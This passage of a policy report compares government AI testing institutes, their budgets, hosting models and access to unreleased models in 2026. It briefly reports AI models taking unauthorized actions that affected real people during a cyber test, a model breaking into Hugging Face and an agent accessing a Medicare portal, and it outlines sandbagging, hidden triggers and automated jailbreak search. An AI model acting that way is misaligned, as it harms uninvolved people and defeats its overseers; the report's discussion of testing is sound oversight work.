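The EU pays contractors for part of its testing. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical help in six lots, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of the lots cover one danger each: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and wider harm to society. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Belgija*, requires the contractors to hold workshops with the office to work out how harm could happen and how much risk is too much, then build tests that only the Commission may use.

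The weapons lot was worth €1.8 million and the cyber lot €2 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*. These are small sums for such work. At the prices given earlier, buying twenty unpublished software flaws could use up most of the cyber lot, leaving little money to build tests from them.

A group led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the weapons lot. It will supply benchmarks, threat descriptions and assessments of leading models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its members include SecureBio, which had already won a contract for biological tests from the American center (SecureBio (2026)).

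Buying tests helps an office that struggles to hire, because a contractor can pay market salaries and already has the biologists. But about nine months passed between the call for bids and SecureBio's announcement in February 2026, roughly the time Anthropic took to go from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. The office also needs its own experts to tell a good test from a poor one.

When several governments buy from one supplier, they may share its mistakes. If SecureBio's biologists overlooked a route to a dangerous pathogen, both the American and the European tests might miss it, and officials could take the matching results as confirmation.

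Still, a poorer country could be the supplier's next customer. The supplier has already hired the specialists and learned how to write the tasks, so another set should cost less than the first. The country couldn't get a copy of the European tests, because those belong to the Commission alone.

#### Legal powers

The AI Office has legal powers that neither of the other bodies has. Since August 2, 2026, it can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and companies that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, as Stan reports. The Commission can also interview a company's staff and shut its models out of the EU market.

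These powers have so far had less effect than they could. The law generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could act when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Limits on staff and money have also slowed enforcement, according to the New York Times article that Uuk summarizes. To use its legal right to examine models, the office needs people who know how to examine them. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

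### How the American center stopped reporting

CAISI struggled to keep a director in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with the size of its budget. In April it got a new director, whom the administration fired within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

During the same months, the center stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. By August, members of Congress were asking why. An anonymous newsletter, Roko's Basilisk, blames a June order that moved testing into classified channels. The order can't be the whole explanation, because the center tested Kimi K3 with AISI in July and the results are public. The order may have covered only American models, or the newsletter may be wrong.

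In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited those two to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

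Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge of such decisions. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News.

Some evidence supports the hope that CAISI would gain prominence. The center has a role in the administration's plan for testing models before release. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, which interrupted British access for 17 days. No budget could have given the center that influence. But it has not received the extra money, even though OpenAI also asked policymakers to increase its funding.

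The critics have not identified any altered findings, but without published reports, outsiders could not detect one. The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where a government agency crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. If the agency stopped sharing them, buyers would not learn which cars were dangerous, even if the agency did.

Closeness to political leaders is not enough to explain the center's silence, because AISI publishes even though it belongs to a government department, one of its leaders advises the prime minister, and its director is only interim. AISI can publish because the British government has so far wanted its results to be public, though a later government could change its mind. AISI's place in government may already be changing, since the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) was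 addressed in September 2026 to the AI minister at a new department that combines business, science and trade.

The center may have become more useful to the White House but less useful to everyone else. A ministry in Ghana that relied on the center's reports would have lost them, even though the center's budget stayed at $10 million. The ministry could still read AISI's reports, but it would now rely more on one institute, whose access to unreleased models depends on the goodwill of American companies.

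Members of both parties have introduced bills in both houses of Congress to give the center a basis in law. Such a law would make the center harder for a president to abolish, but it would help readers in other countries only if it also required the center to publish its findings.

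## Institutes with smaller budgets

Most governments that test AI models spend far less than Britain does, so their institutes are a better guide to what a poorer country could afford. The table covers eight countries. A dash means the information is not in any official document cited in this section. Dollar amounts use rough exchange rates.

| Country | Founded | Host | Money | Staff | Computing | Published tests |
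|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | IPA, a government technology agency | ¥8.8 billion ($59 million) in extra funds for fiscal 2025 | About 30 | Test system under construction | Joint tests, a free testing tool |
| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute | – | 8 from ETRI at the start, about 30 planned | – | Joint tests |
| Singapore | May 2024 | A center at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million over five years, for the whole center | – | – | Joint tests |
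| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation department, with two research bodies | C$50 million over five years (about $7 million a year) | – | – | Joint tests |
| Australia | November 2025 (announced) | Industry department | A$29.8 million over four years (about $5 million a year) | – | – | Joint tests |
| France | February 2025 | Several existing state bodies | – | – | – | Joint tests |
| India | January 2025 (announced) | National AI program, with partner institutions | About $2 million at first, for all trust and safety work | – | – | – |
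| Kenya | – | – | – | – | – | Joint tests |

Most of the founding dates come from a map that the Japan AI Safety Institute published in May 2026. India and Brazil don't belong to the International Network, and Brazil doesn't appear to have a comparable institute.

### Checking the budgets

Several of these figures are often quoted misleadingly, including Canada's, which is a five-year total that is easy to mistake for an annual budget. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives an initial budget of C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. Dias gives $36.5 million for the Canadian institute in 2025. That is almost exactly C$50 million in US dollars, so it is probably the five-year total, which would make it about five times too high for a single year.

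Swensrude (2026) reports in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* that Canada's June 2026 AI strategy includes C$50 million for the institute. If this is new money, it doubles the institute's funding, but the government may be counting the original C$50 million again.

Australia's industry minister, Ayres, announced A$29.9 million for the country's institute in December 2025, when the government published its National AI Plan. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a list of spending prepared for the Senate, lists A$29.8 million over four years, followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute gets only A$3.5 million in its first financial year, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. That leaves an average of about A$8.8 million for each of the next three years. The permanent budget will be about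 10% below that average, even before inflation.

A senator complained that this funding was modest compared with what Britain and Canada spend. Canada spends about 1.5 times as much per year, and Britain about 16 times as much.

Singapore's S$50 million grant funds the Digital Trust Centre, a research center at Nanyang Technological University that works on several kinds of trust technology and also houses the institute. The grant is therefore not the institute's own budget. It began in October 2022, 19 months before the institute existed, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*. The Edge Markets reported that the money would cover five years, so it should run out in autumn 2027 unless the government renews it.

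Japan's funding has grown fastest. The institute received ¥380 million (about $2.5 million) in an extra budget for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion in one for fiscal 2025, 23 times as much, according to the Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). But some of the larger sum pays another laboratory to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. Extra budgets are one-off decisions, so an institute can use them to buy equipment but can't safely promise an engineer a permanent job. The regular budget for fiscal 2026 has only ¥1.1 billion for all work on AI governance and no separate line for the institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*.

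### Where to put an institute

Japan's Cabinet Office sorts the existing institutes into three types. Britain and the United States build their own ability to test models, the EU and France work through law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source software and researchers outside government. Japan plans to combine the best of all three. For a country with little money, though, the more pressing choice is which existing organization should house the institute, because the host determines how quickly the institute can start and whom it can hire.

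#### Inside a ministry

Australia made its institute a branch of the industry department. A branch needs no new law, and it can use the department's personnel office, buildings and computer staff. The government announced the institute on November 25, 2025. It planned to have the institute's own testing of leading models working by April 30, 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefs released under freedom of information law. Five months is quick for a government, but the institute had to follow the ordinary government rules for hiring staff and buying computer systems, and the department expected the summer holidays to slow both.

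The branch has four teams, and only one tests models. The others look for emerging risks, advise agencies and keep in touch with regulators. If each employee costs A$250,000 a year, including office space, the average annual budget would pay for about 30 people and nothing else. If they were split evenly among the teams, seven or eight would test models. So even a rich country's institute may have fewer than ten people who do this work.

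The branch also has no legal powers, so it can't demand a model or order a company to fix one. It passes its findings to businesses and the public mainly through the National AI Centre, another part of the government. This arrangement suits an institute that mainly serves other officials, but it is less suitable if the public needs a warning that the minister would prefer to delay. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the government has since proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

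#### Inside a state agency or laboratory

Japan and South Korea placed their institutes in technical agencies, which are a step removed from ministers and already employ engineers. South Korea's institute opened with eight people on loan from its parent agency, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), and planned to reach 18 within about two months and eventually about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. A country could do much the same with its standards bureau, as Eswatini is doing.

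Borrowed staff let an institute open quickly but can leave it without much ability of its own. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute calls itself a "virtual organization", with twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technology bodies taking part. It complains that its members have different rules for handling information and that its layers of management make it hard to respond quickly. Japan's experience suggests that a poor country could slow its institute down by giving every interested ministry a seat, even if the seats are free.

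#### Inside a university

Singapore's institute can draw on a university's researchers, students and equipment, and a university can usually publish results more freely than a ministry. Working with a university may be the easiest way for a small country to get a few good testers, since they may already work there.

The main drawback of using a university is that academics build careers on new methods, whereas a government often needs someone to repeat last month's test on this month's model. A university may also be unable to handle secret material, such as unpublished software flaws. Singapore's arrangement eases the problem of incentives because the state's media and technology authority helps fund the center and can say what it needs.

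#### Grants to outside researchers

Canada's innovation department leads the country's AI safety institute, but other organizations do much of the research. The National Research Council runs projects that the government directs, and CIFAR, a research funding organization, runs its own program (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). The institute also gave C$1 million through CIFAR to a research fund led by the UK's AISI, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

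Grants let a government get help from professors who wouldn't take a civil service job, without building a laboratory. But they are too slow for urgent decisions. A health ministry that must choose a chatbot by March can't wait for a research team to win a grant, hire students and publish. Canada's council projects can fill that gap, but a country that copied only the grants would have no one to do urgent tests. When Canada's institute opened, the government also hadn't decided which risks to test for or whether to seek access to models before release, a senior official told The Logic.

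#### A federation or a hub

France connected existing bodies instead of founding a new one. Its institute, INESIA, brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a team of data scientists that supports regulators. This saves the cost of new buildings and managers, and the measurement laboratory already knows how to test products. But each member keeps its own priorities, and outsiders can't easily tell how much France spends on testing AI.

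India chose a central hub that gives work to universities and other partners. This suits a country with many languages, because a partner in Chennai can write tests in Tamil while another in Kolkata writes them in Bengali. The hub needs good testers of its own to make sure that both partners use the same standard, so that a ministry can compare their results.

Both forms depend on having strong laboratories to connect. A country with one good computer science department would gain little from a federation and should probably put the institute in that department.

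### Two projects from team to result

Japan's institute published two guides, one on what to look for when evaluating an AI system and another on red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Companies struggled to use them because turning general advice into test questions took expertise and a lot of trial and error. So in September 2025 the institute released Japan's main testing product, a free tool with a dataset. The next month, about ten companies joined a task force to discuss what to add to it. The institute and the companies presented the outcome to roughly 100 people at a public meeting in February 2026.

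The project produced software that other people can use, but no assessment of any particular model. The institute relied heavily on others to build the software. According to the Cabinet Office, contractors including the electronics company NEC developed a tool that automatically checks for harmful answers, and the institute published it under its own name. That tool is apparently the project's software. The institute also published a dataset from the National Institute of Informatics under its own name.

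The Cabinet Office concluded in April 2026 that the institute lacked the people and money to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and had produced only guides for companies. This harsh assessment gives the tool slightly too little credit, but the basic point is right. A contractor can deliver software in a few months, but an institute loses the contractor's skills when the contract ends. By July the institute had replaced its six teams with three, one of them for evaluation and research.

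Australia helped produce a published result without having an institute. In early 2025 it joined the International Network's test of safeguards in ten languages, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the government drew on researchers at Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO. In July 2025 Australia joined a second exercise, on AI agents, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

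Both exercises ended before the government announced its institute in November. Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us* still accurately describes them as part of the country's testing record, but they show what CSIRO's researchers could do rather than what A$29.8 million has bought. In July 2026 the assistant science minister called the institute "a national testing capability" (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*), but a published test of the institute's own would be better evidence of that capability.

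Japan's experience shows poorer countries that founding an institute doesn't by itself produce people who can test models. Australia's shows that a country with good researchers can contribute to testing before it has an institute.

### What is known about Kenya's institute

Kenya matters to other African governments because it is the only African country in the International Network. However, it isn't clear that Kenya has an institute in the usual sense. The Japanese map gives founding dates for the institutes or equivalent bodies of Canada, South Korea, Singapore, France and others, but lists Kenya only as a participant in the network.

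The Australian government's description of the language test supports this. It lists Kenya among countries represented by "AI Safety Institutes and government mandated offices," so the Kenyan participant may have been an office with other duties. None of the official documents cited here identifies a Kenyan institute's legal basis, host, staff, budget or computing resources. AICE Africa, Eswatini's Kenyan partner, is a separate body and not evidence of a state institute.

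A country may be doing more work than the available information shows. Kenya had the fullest record of any African country in the Global Index on Responsible AI. It also took part in the language test, and its officials have exchanged views with the Japanese institute. A few people in a ministry could do all this without a dedicated budget by borrowing a university's researchers for each exercise, as Australia did.

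This is partly good news for a neighbor such as Uganda or Tanzania, because it suggests that a country can join the network's work without first paying for an institute. But Uganda can't copy an organization whose design and costs it doesn't know. It also doesn't know whether Kenya could test a model alone, or whom to call in Nairobi about a dangerous one.

Kenya could fix this with a one-page notice. If it doesn't, someone could request the information under the access to information law Kenya has had since 2016. Many of the details about Australia's institute are public only because of a freedom of information request.

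### A yearly budget for ten people

Suppose a lower-middle-income country, such as Kenya or Ghana, sets up a unit of ten people. It has a director at $50,000 a year, five testers at $30,000 each, a security engineer at $35,000, two specialists in local languages and health at $24,000 each, and an administrator at $17,000. Salaries total $300,000 a year. Pensions, insurance and office space add 20%.

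Each year, the unit runs the large agent suite described earlier on four leading closed models, at about $20,000 each with caching, and gives 20 other products a quick test at $500 each. It rents one H100 card all year to run small open models and automated judges, and a server with eight H200 cards for 30 days to test a larger open model. Both rentals are at the November 2026 prices given earlier.

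It also builds two sets of 500 questions and runs two safeguard tests with experts and native speakers. The network met five times between November 2024 and February 2026, so the budget covers sending two people to four meetings a year at $4,000 a trip. Pay, travel costs and the $60,000 for security are assumptions.

| Item | What it covers | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Ten people, with 20% for benefits and office space | $360,000 | 56% |
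| Model access | Four agent suites, 20 quick tests | $90,000 | 14% |
| Rented chips | One H100 all year, eight H200s for 30 days | $65,000 | 10% |
| Secure systems | Separate network, laptops, backups, an outside security check | $60,000 | 9% |
| Test data | Two question sets, two safeguard tests | $40,000 | 6% |
| Travel | Eight trips | $32,000 | 5% |
| Total | | $647,000 | 100% |

Staff cost more than everything else combined. The whole unit costs about an eighth of what Australia spends in an average year, and India's initial allocation for trust and safety would fund it for three years.

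The result depends on caching. Without it, each agent suite costs up to $84,000, and the unit would spend more on tokens than on staff as soon as it tested five leading models a year. With caching, it could test 17 before that happened. Setting up caching properly is therefore one of the most valuable things a tester in the unit can do, since it saves up to $256,000 a year on four models, which is more than the five testers' combined pay.

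The budget leaves out hacking tests in which agents can reach the open internet. A secure environment for those tests, assumed earlier to cost $300,000 a year, would raise the total to almost $950,000. Six countries sharing the environment would pay $50,000 each. A unit working alone should confine its agents to copies of networks and accept that some attacks won't work there.

At least $187,000 of the budget, for tokens, chips and travel, is priced in dollars. If the local currency lost a fifth of its value against the dollar, those items would cost 25% more in local money and the whole budget would rise by about 7%. The finance ministry could set aside a reserve to cover the increase, or the unit could buy some of its tokens in advance if the developer allows it.

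If a university or standards bureau hosted the unit and provided office space, benefits and secure systems for free, the unit would save $120,000, less than a fifth of its budget. The better reason to use a host is that the unit can start work sooner, without waiting for a new law.

### Keeping the staff

The salaries are the weakest assumption in this budget. A tester who can run test suites for AI agents can also work remotely for a foreign company that pays in dollars. If the unit had to double the pay of its five testers and its security engineer, the total would rise by $222,000 to about $869,000, and staff costs would make up two thirds of it.

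Higher pay can be worth the money if it keeps testers longer. Suppose a new tester needs six months to become useful. If testers leave after 18 months, the unit pays for a year and a half to get one year of useful work. At $36,000 a year with benefits, that useful year costs $54,000. If they stay for three years, each useful year costs $43,200. The unit could therefore pay testers up to 25% more to stay for three years without spending more per useful year.

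Rich countries have the same problem. In its annual report, the Japanese institute attributes its difficulty in hiring partly to limits on civil servants' pay. In December 2025 a committee of the ruling party proposed letting the institute set experts' salaries flexibly and pay them more than civil servants. The same day, the prime minister told ministers to aim for a staff of 200. The Cabinet Office plans for only 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

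Japan's government has asked ministries to lend its AI institute 13 officials for one or two years each. Three would do administrative work, three would handle AI security and national security, and most of the others would work on guidelines for fields like health and finance. Borrowing officials costs the institute little because they already work for the state. But this suits administration better than testing, because a tester on loan for a year would spend half that time learning the job.

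Japan also lets the director of its institute, Akiko Murakami, remain an executive at the insurance group Sompo. A small country could hire an experienced director this way for much less than a full salary. It would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, though, especially if the director's other employer sells or uses the products that the institute tests.

South Korea effectively removed the salary cap for researchers at state-funded institutes and let these institutes spend their technology royalties on pay, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. ETRI, which hosts the AI safety institute, gained the most because it earns large royalties. Few poor countries have a laboratory with that kind of royalty income. A standards bureau could raise money by charging companies for certificates, but its testers' pay would then depend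 on the companies they judge.

Canada's grants partly avoid the problem, because researchers can work on AI safety without giving up a university post. A ten-person unit could similarly share two of its testers with a university. The testers would gain students, a chance to publish and a second salary. They would have less time for testing, but might stay at the unit longer.

Some testers will leave, so the unit should make sure its tests don't depend on them. If only one person knows how to run the hospital chatbot test, the ministry loses the test when that person resigns. The unit could write its tests in shared software such as Inspect, keep a record of every run and have two people learn each test. This would take a little time each month and be far less work than starting again.

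## Who gets to test a model before release

The ten-person unit budgeted above could pay for the tokens to test a leading model, but it couldn't make a developer share one before release. Lack of access limits pre-release testing more than lack of computing power does. The developers of closed models decide who tests them early, and in 2026 the US government began to influence those decisions. Even Britain lost its early access for several weeks.

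### The access disputes of 2026

In early April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company didn't release it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for repairing important software before attackers get similar tools. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes 12 main partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed ones. The US government and AISI also had access, and AISI published its test results the same month. OpenAI soon offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to the European Commission and to security teams it had verified.

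Most of these organizations were given access to the model so they could search their own software for flaws, while AISI was given access to find out what the model could do. A small country might want access for both purposes, but in April it probably would not have had it for either.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and seven members of the EU. Of the 14, only India isn't rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

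How Anthropic chooses partners partly explains this. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A bank that serves only Kenyans can't reach that figure, because Kenya has fewer than 60 million people. The bank still benefits when a partner repairs an operating system the bank uses, but it has to find the flaws in its own software without the model.

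#### Washington's part

The US government agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May to test their models before release, and also updated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of June 2 then set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days for powerful new models before launch.

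Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards, and Anthropic had released it for general use. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company shut both models off for everyone. The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, as Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future models before release.

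OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without an order. On June 26 it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

In July CNBC reported that the companies now needed government approval for their lists of early users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) calls the approval program Gold Eagle. The White House disputed CNBC's report. According to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, an official said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies." CNBC relied on two unnamed people, but the events of June make their account plausible. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 was hardly voluntary, because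 the company had seen what happened to Anthropic.

By August the Trump administration had finished its framework for reviewing models but had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Other governments therefore can't see which dangers the American review covers. The review applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

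#### Britain's lost weeks

On September 9, news broke that Anthropic had reportedly not given the UK's AISI access to its new model, Mythos 5.1. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, apparently without AISI testing.

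Two days later Politico reported that the reason was a White House request that both companies keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request in order to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it hadn't previously stopped AISI from testing Anthropic's models before release.

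On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The companies and President Trump's representatives did not immediately answer questions about the report (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

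The two press reports were 17 days apart, but the interruption lasted longer for Anthropic's models, at least 32 days counting from the news about Mythos 5.1. AISI has since tested OpenAI's newest models. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the institute had built.

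### What this means for smaller countries

Britain lost access without any public warning, even though it had a close alliance with the United States, a record of useful tests and a minister US officials would listen to. A country with none of these advantages should expect to wait longer and may not be able to get a refusal reversed.

Such a country may also need permission from both the developer and the White House. A developer might be glad to have an institute in Ghana test its safeguards in Hausa, but if CNBC's account is right, the White House could remove the institute from the list.

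The order of testing matters too. Suppose a developer gives a model to American agencies 30 days before launch, and they keep it to themselves for 25 days. If the launch date doesn't move, AISI has five days left to test it. An institute that has to wait for AISI to finish gets no time to test it before release.

The June ban matters even to governments that never wanted early access. Fable 5 was already on the market, so a ministry in Nairobi comparing it with other products would have lost access for more than two weeks. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that the ban could persuade foreign governments not to build their future on American AI. It would cost a ministry less to keep a second product ready than to give up American products. It could also test an open-weight model as a reserve, since nobody else can switch off a copy running on the ministry's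 own server.

### What access consists of

Permission to test a model can come with very different levels of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defense institute RUSI, uses three levels from earlier research. The questions in the last column are examples.

| Level | What the tester gets | A question it can help answer |
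|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Answers, refusals and basic documents | Does the chatbot advise nurses correctly in Kiswahili? |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also some internal data, the model's raw reasoning, the ability to retrain it, and the developer's test results | What can the model do once retraining has weakened its refusals? |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also the full weights, training data and development records | Did the training data include the test questions? |

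A developer can switch off the filters or refusals that ordinary users meet and still show a tester only inputs and outputs. Since refusals hide what a model can do, a small institute that wants to measure dangerous abilities should ask for a version without these safeguards before it asks for the weights. This is less risky for the developer because the weights stay on its own servers.

There is some risk, however. During AISI's July incident, some of the runs that went wrong were tests of Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. A developer could reasonably refuse to give a version without these safeguards to an institute that has no secure place to run it.

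#### Days and rate limits

Short deadlines and shared connections with usage caps can limit a test as much as the level of access does. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organization METR, told Axios that both problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side."

If four testers share a connection limited to 500,000 tokens a minute for five days, each gets 125,000 tokens a minute, or 900 million over the five days. That is enough for 30 runs of a hard hacking task that uses 30 million tokens a run. At the Opus price used earlier, each tester's tokens would cost about $5,000, which even a small unit could afford.

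If all 30 runs fail, the model could still have a success rate as high as 9.5%, using the same 95% limit as before. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 63% chance of getting in at least once. A tester with three weeks and the whole connection could make about 500 runs. If those all failed, the limit would fall to 0.6%, and the attacker's chance over ten tries to about 6%. This tester would need about $85,000 for tokens, so money would again be a constraint, but only after the developer had granted much better terms.

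#### Why developers hold back

Developers fear that a tester could leak their secrets, lose a password to criminals or keep access after the test ends. Hurel and colleagues list these dangers, along with theft of the model and tampering with it. Their report draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from the leading AI companies, and Google supported the project. It may therefore give the developers' worries more weight than testers would.

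These worries justify more caution about sharing weights than about letting testers connect to the developer's servers. A tester in Accra who can only send prompts has no copy of the model to lose. The developers' own security isn't perfect either. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models, as Butcher notes.

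### When black-box access is enough

Casper and others argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a small share of possible prompts, and they tend to choose ones that seem natural to them. They may therefore miss a dangerous answer that appears only after an odd string of words.

Software with access to a model's internal workings can search for a string that gets the model to give a forbidden answer. It calculates how each small change to a prompt affects the chance of that answer, keeps the changes that raise that chance and repeats the process.

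Black-box results are also easy to misinterpret. Suppose a chatbot gives worse advice about patients with Hausa names. The cause might be the names, or the questions with Hausa names might mention different symptoms. A tester can find out which by changing only the names. But if the developer has put a hidden filter between the user and the model, the tester may mistake the filter's effect for the model's behavior. Casper and others therefore also want auditors to see documents about how the developer trained and deployed the model.

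The argument is strongest for claims that a model can't or won't do something. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, or have a hidden instruction that takes effect only after a certain word. Failing to find such behavior from outside is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

Black-box access is enough to prove that a fault exists. If a chatbot tells a nurse to give a child ten times the safe dose, the ministry doesn't need the weights to know the answer is dangerous. Black-box access is also enough to compare two products as clinics will use them. For these purposes, white-box access might even distract a small team, since the ministry is buying the whole product, including its filters.

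A country that wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs more access, but so do most independent testers. Hurel and colleagues describe how widely companies differ in the access they give outsiders, with some giving almost none to unreleased models.

### Minimum terms for an outside test

Testers have tried to stop developers from offering access too poor to be useful. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organizations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A national institute could base its own agreements on these conditions.

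To keep the tester independent, the agreement should let the developer correct errors in the report and remove trade secrets, but not block publication or make payment depend on the result. The report should state how many days the test lasted, the rate limit, the model version and whether the safeguards were on, so that readers can tell a thorough test from a quick one.

The terms of access should contain numbers. An institute can work out the connection it needs from a simple formula:

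tokens per minute = runs × tokens per run ÷ minutes available

A tester that wants 100 runs of 30 million tokens each in ten days needs about 208,000 tokens a minute reserved for it. It should also ask for the version the developer intends to release, because results from an earlier version may no longer hold after further training.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives no numbers for how much access or time outside evaluators should get. Companies that sign it promise them "sufficient access, information, time and resources," including, where appropriate, access to the model's internals and to versions without safeguards. Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. A company could offer five days on a shared connection and argue that it had kept its promise.

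### How a small country could get access

The cheapest way for an institute to get access to a model before release is to ask the developer. AISI built its testing on voluntary agreements, and Anthropic has said that it will give priority to safety testers, among others, when it expands Glasswing again. An institute could offer something the developer lacks, such as testers who know both Hausa and computer security. But the developer can end a voluntary agreement if the institute publishes something embarrassing, and the September dispute showed that a third party can interrupt one.

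#### Conditions in a contract

A ministry has more control when it is the buyer. Before signing a contract, it can require bidders to provide a test account, keep the same model version during the test and give notice before replacing it. Notice is especially useful because developers update models often. If a hospital's supplier must wait 14 days before switching to a new model, the ministry can test that model before the hospital's patients depend on it, even though it is already on sale elsewhere.

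This gives the country its own release date. The ministry only needs to see the model before the country's clinics use it, even if the model is already available elsewhere.

The size of the contract limits what the ministry can demand. If it buys accounts for 5,000 nurses at $20 each a month, the contract is worth $1.2 million a year, which is unlikely to persuade a leading developer to share an unreleased model. A local company that builds its chatbot on that developer's model would care much more about the contract. It couldn't provide the weights, but it could share its own test records and, if the developer keeps the old version running, delay an update. A purchasing contract also doesn't address misuse by criminals, who don't buy through the ministry.

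#### Market law

A law can make unwilling developers give a government access to their models, and the EU's law has allowed this since August 2026. But that law generally doesn't cover testing before release, so it is more useful for getting access to models already on the market than to those still in development.

A small country would struggle to copy the EU's fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine would equal about two months of its sales there, and it would probably pay rather than leave. If it earned a thousandth of its revenue in Ghana, the same fine would equal 30 years of its sales there, and it would do better to leave. A smaller fine might keep the developer in the country, but would also give it less reason to obey.

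A law that applies to local banks and hospitals is more realistic. A regulator could forbid them from using a model for lending or diagnosis until someone has tested it. The developer would have to cooperate only if it wanted those customers, and the regulator could enforce the rule against organizations it already supervises.

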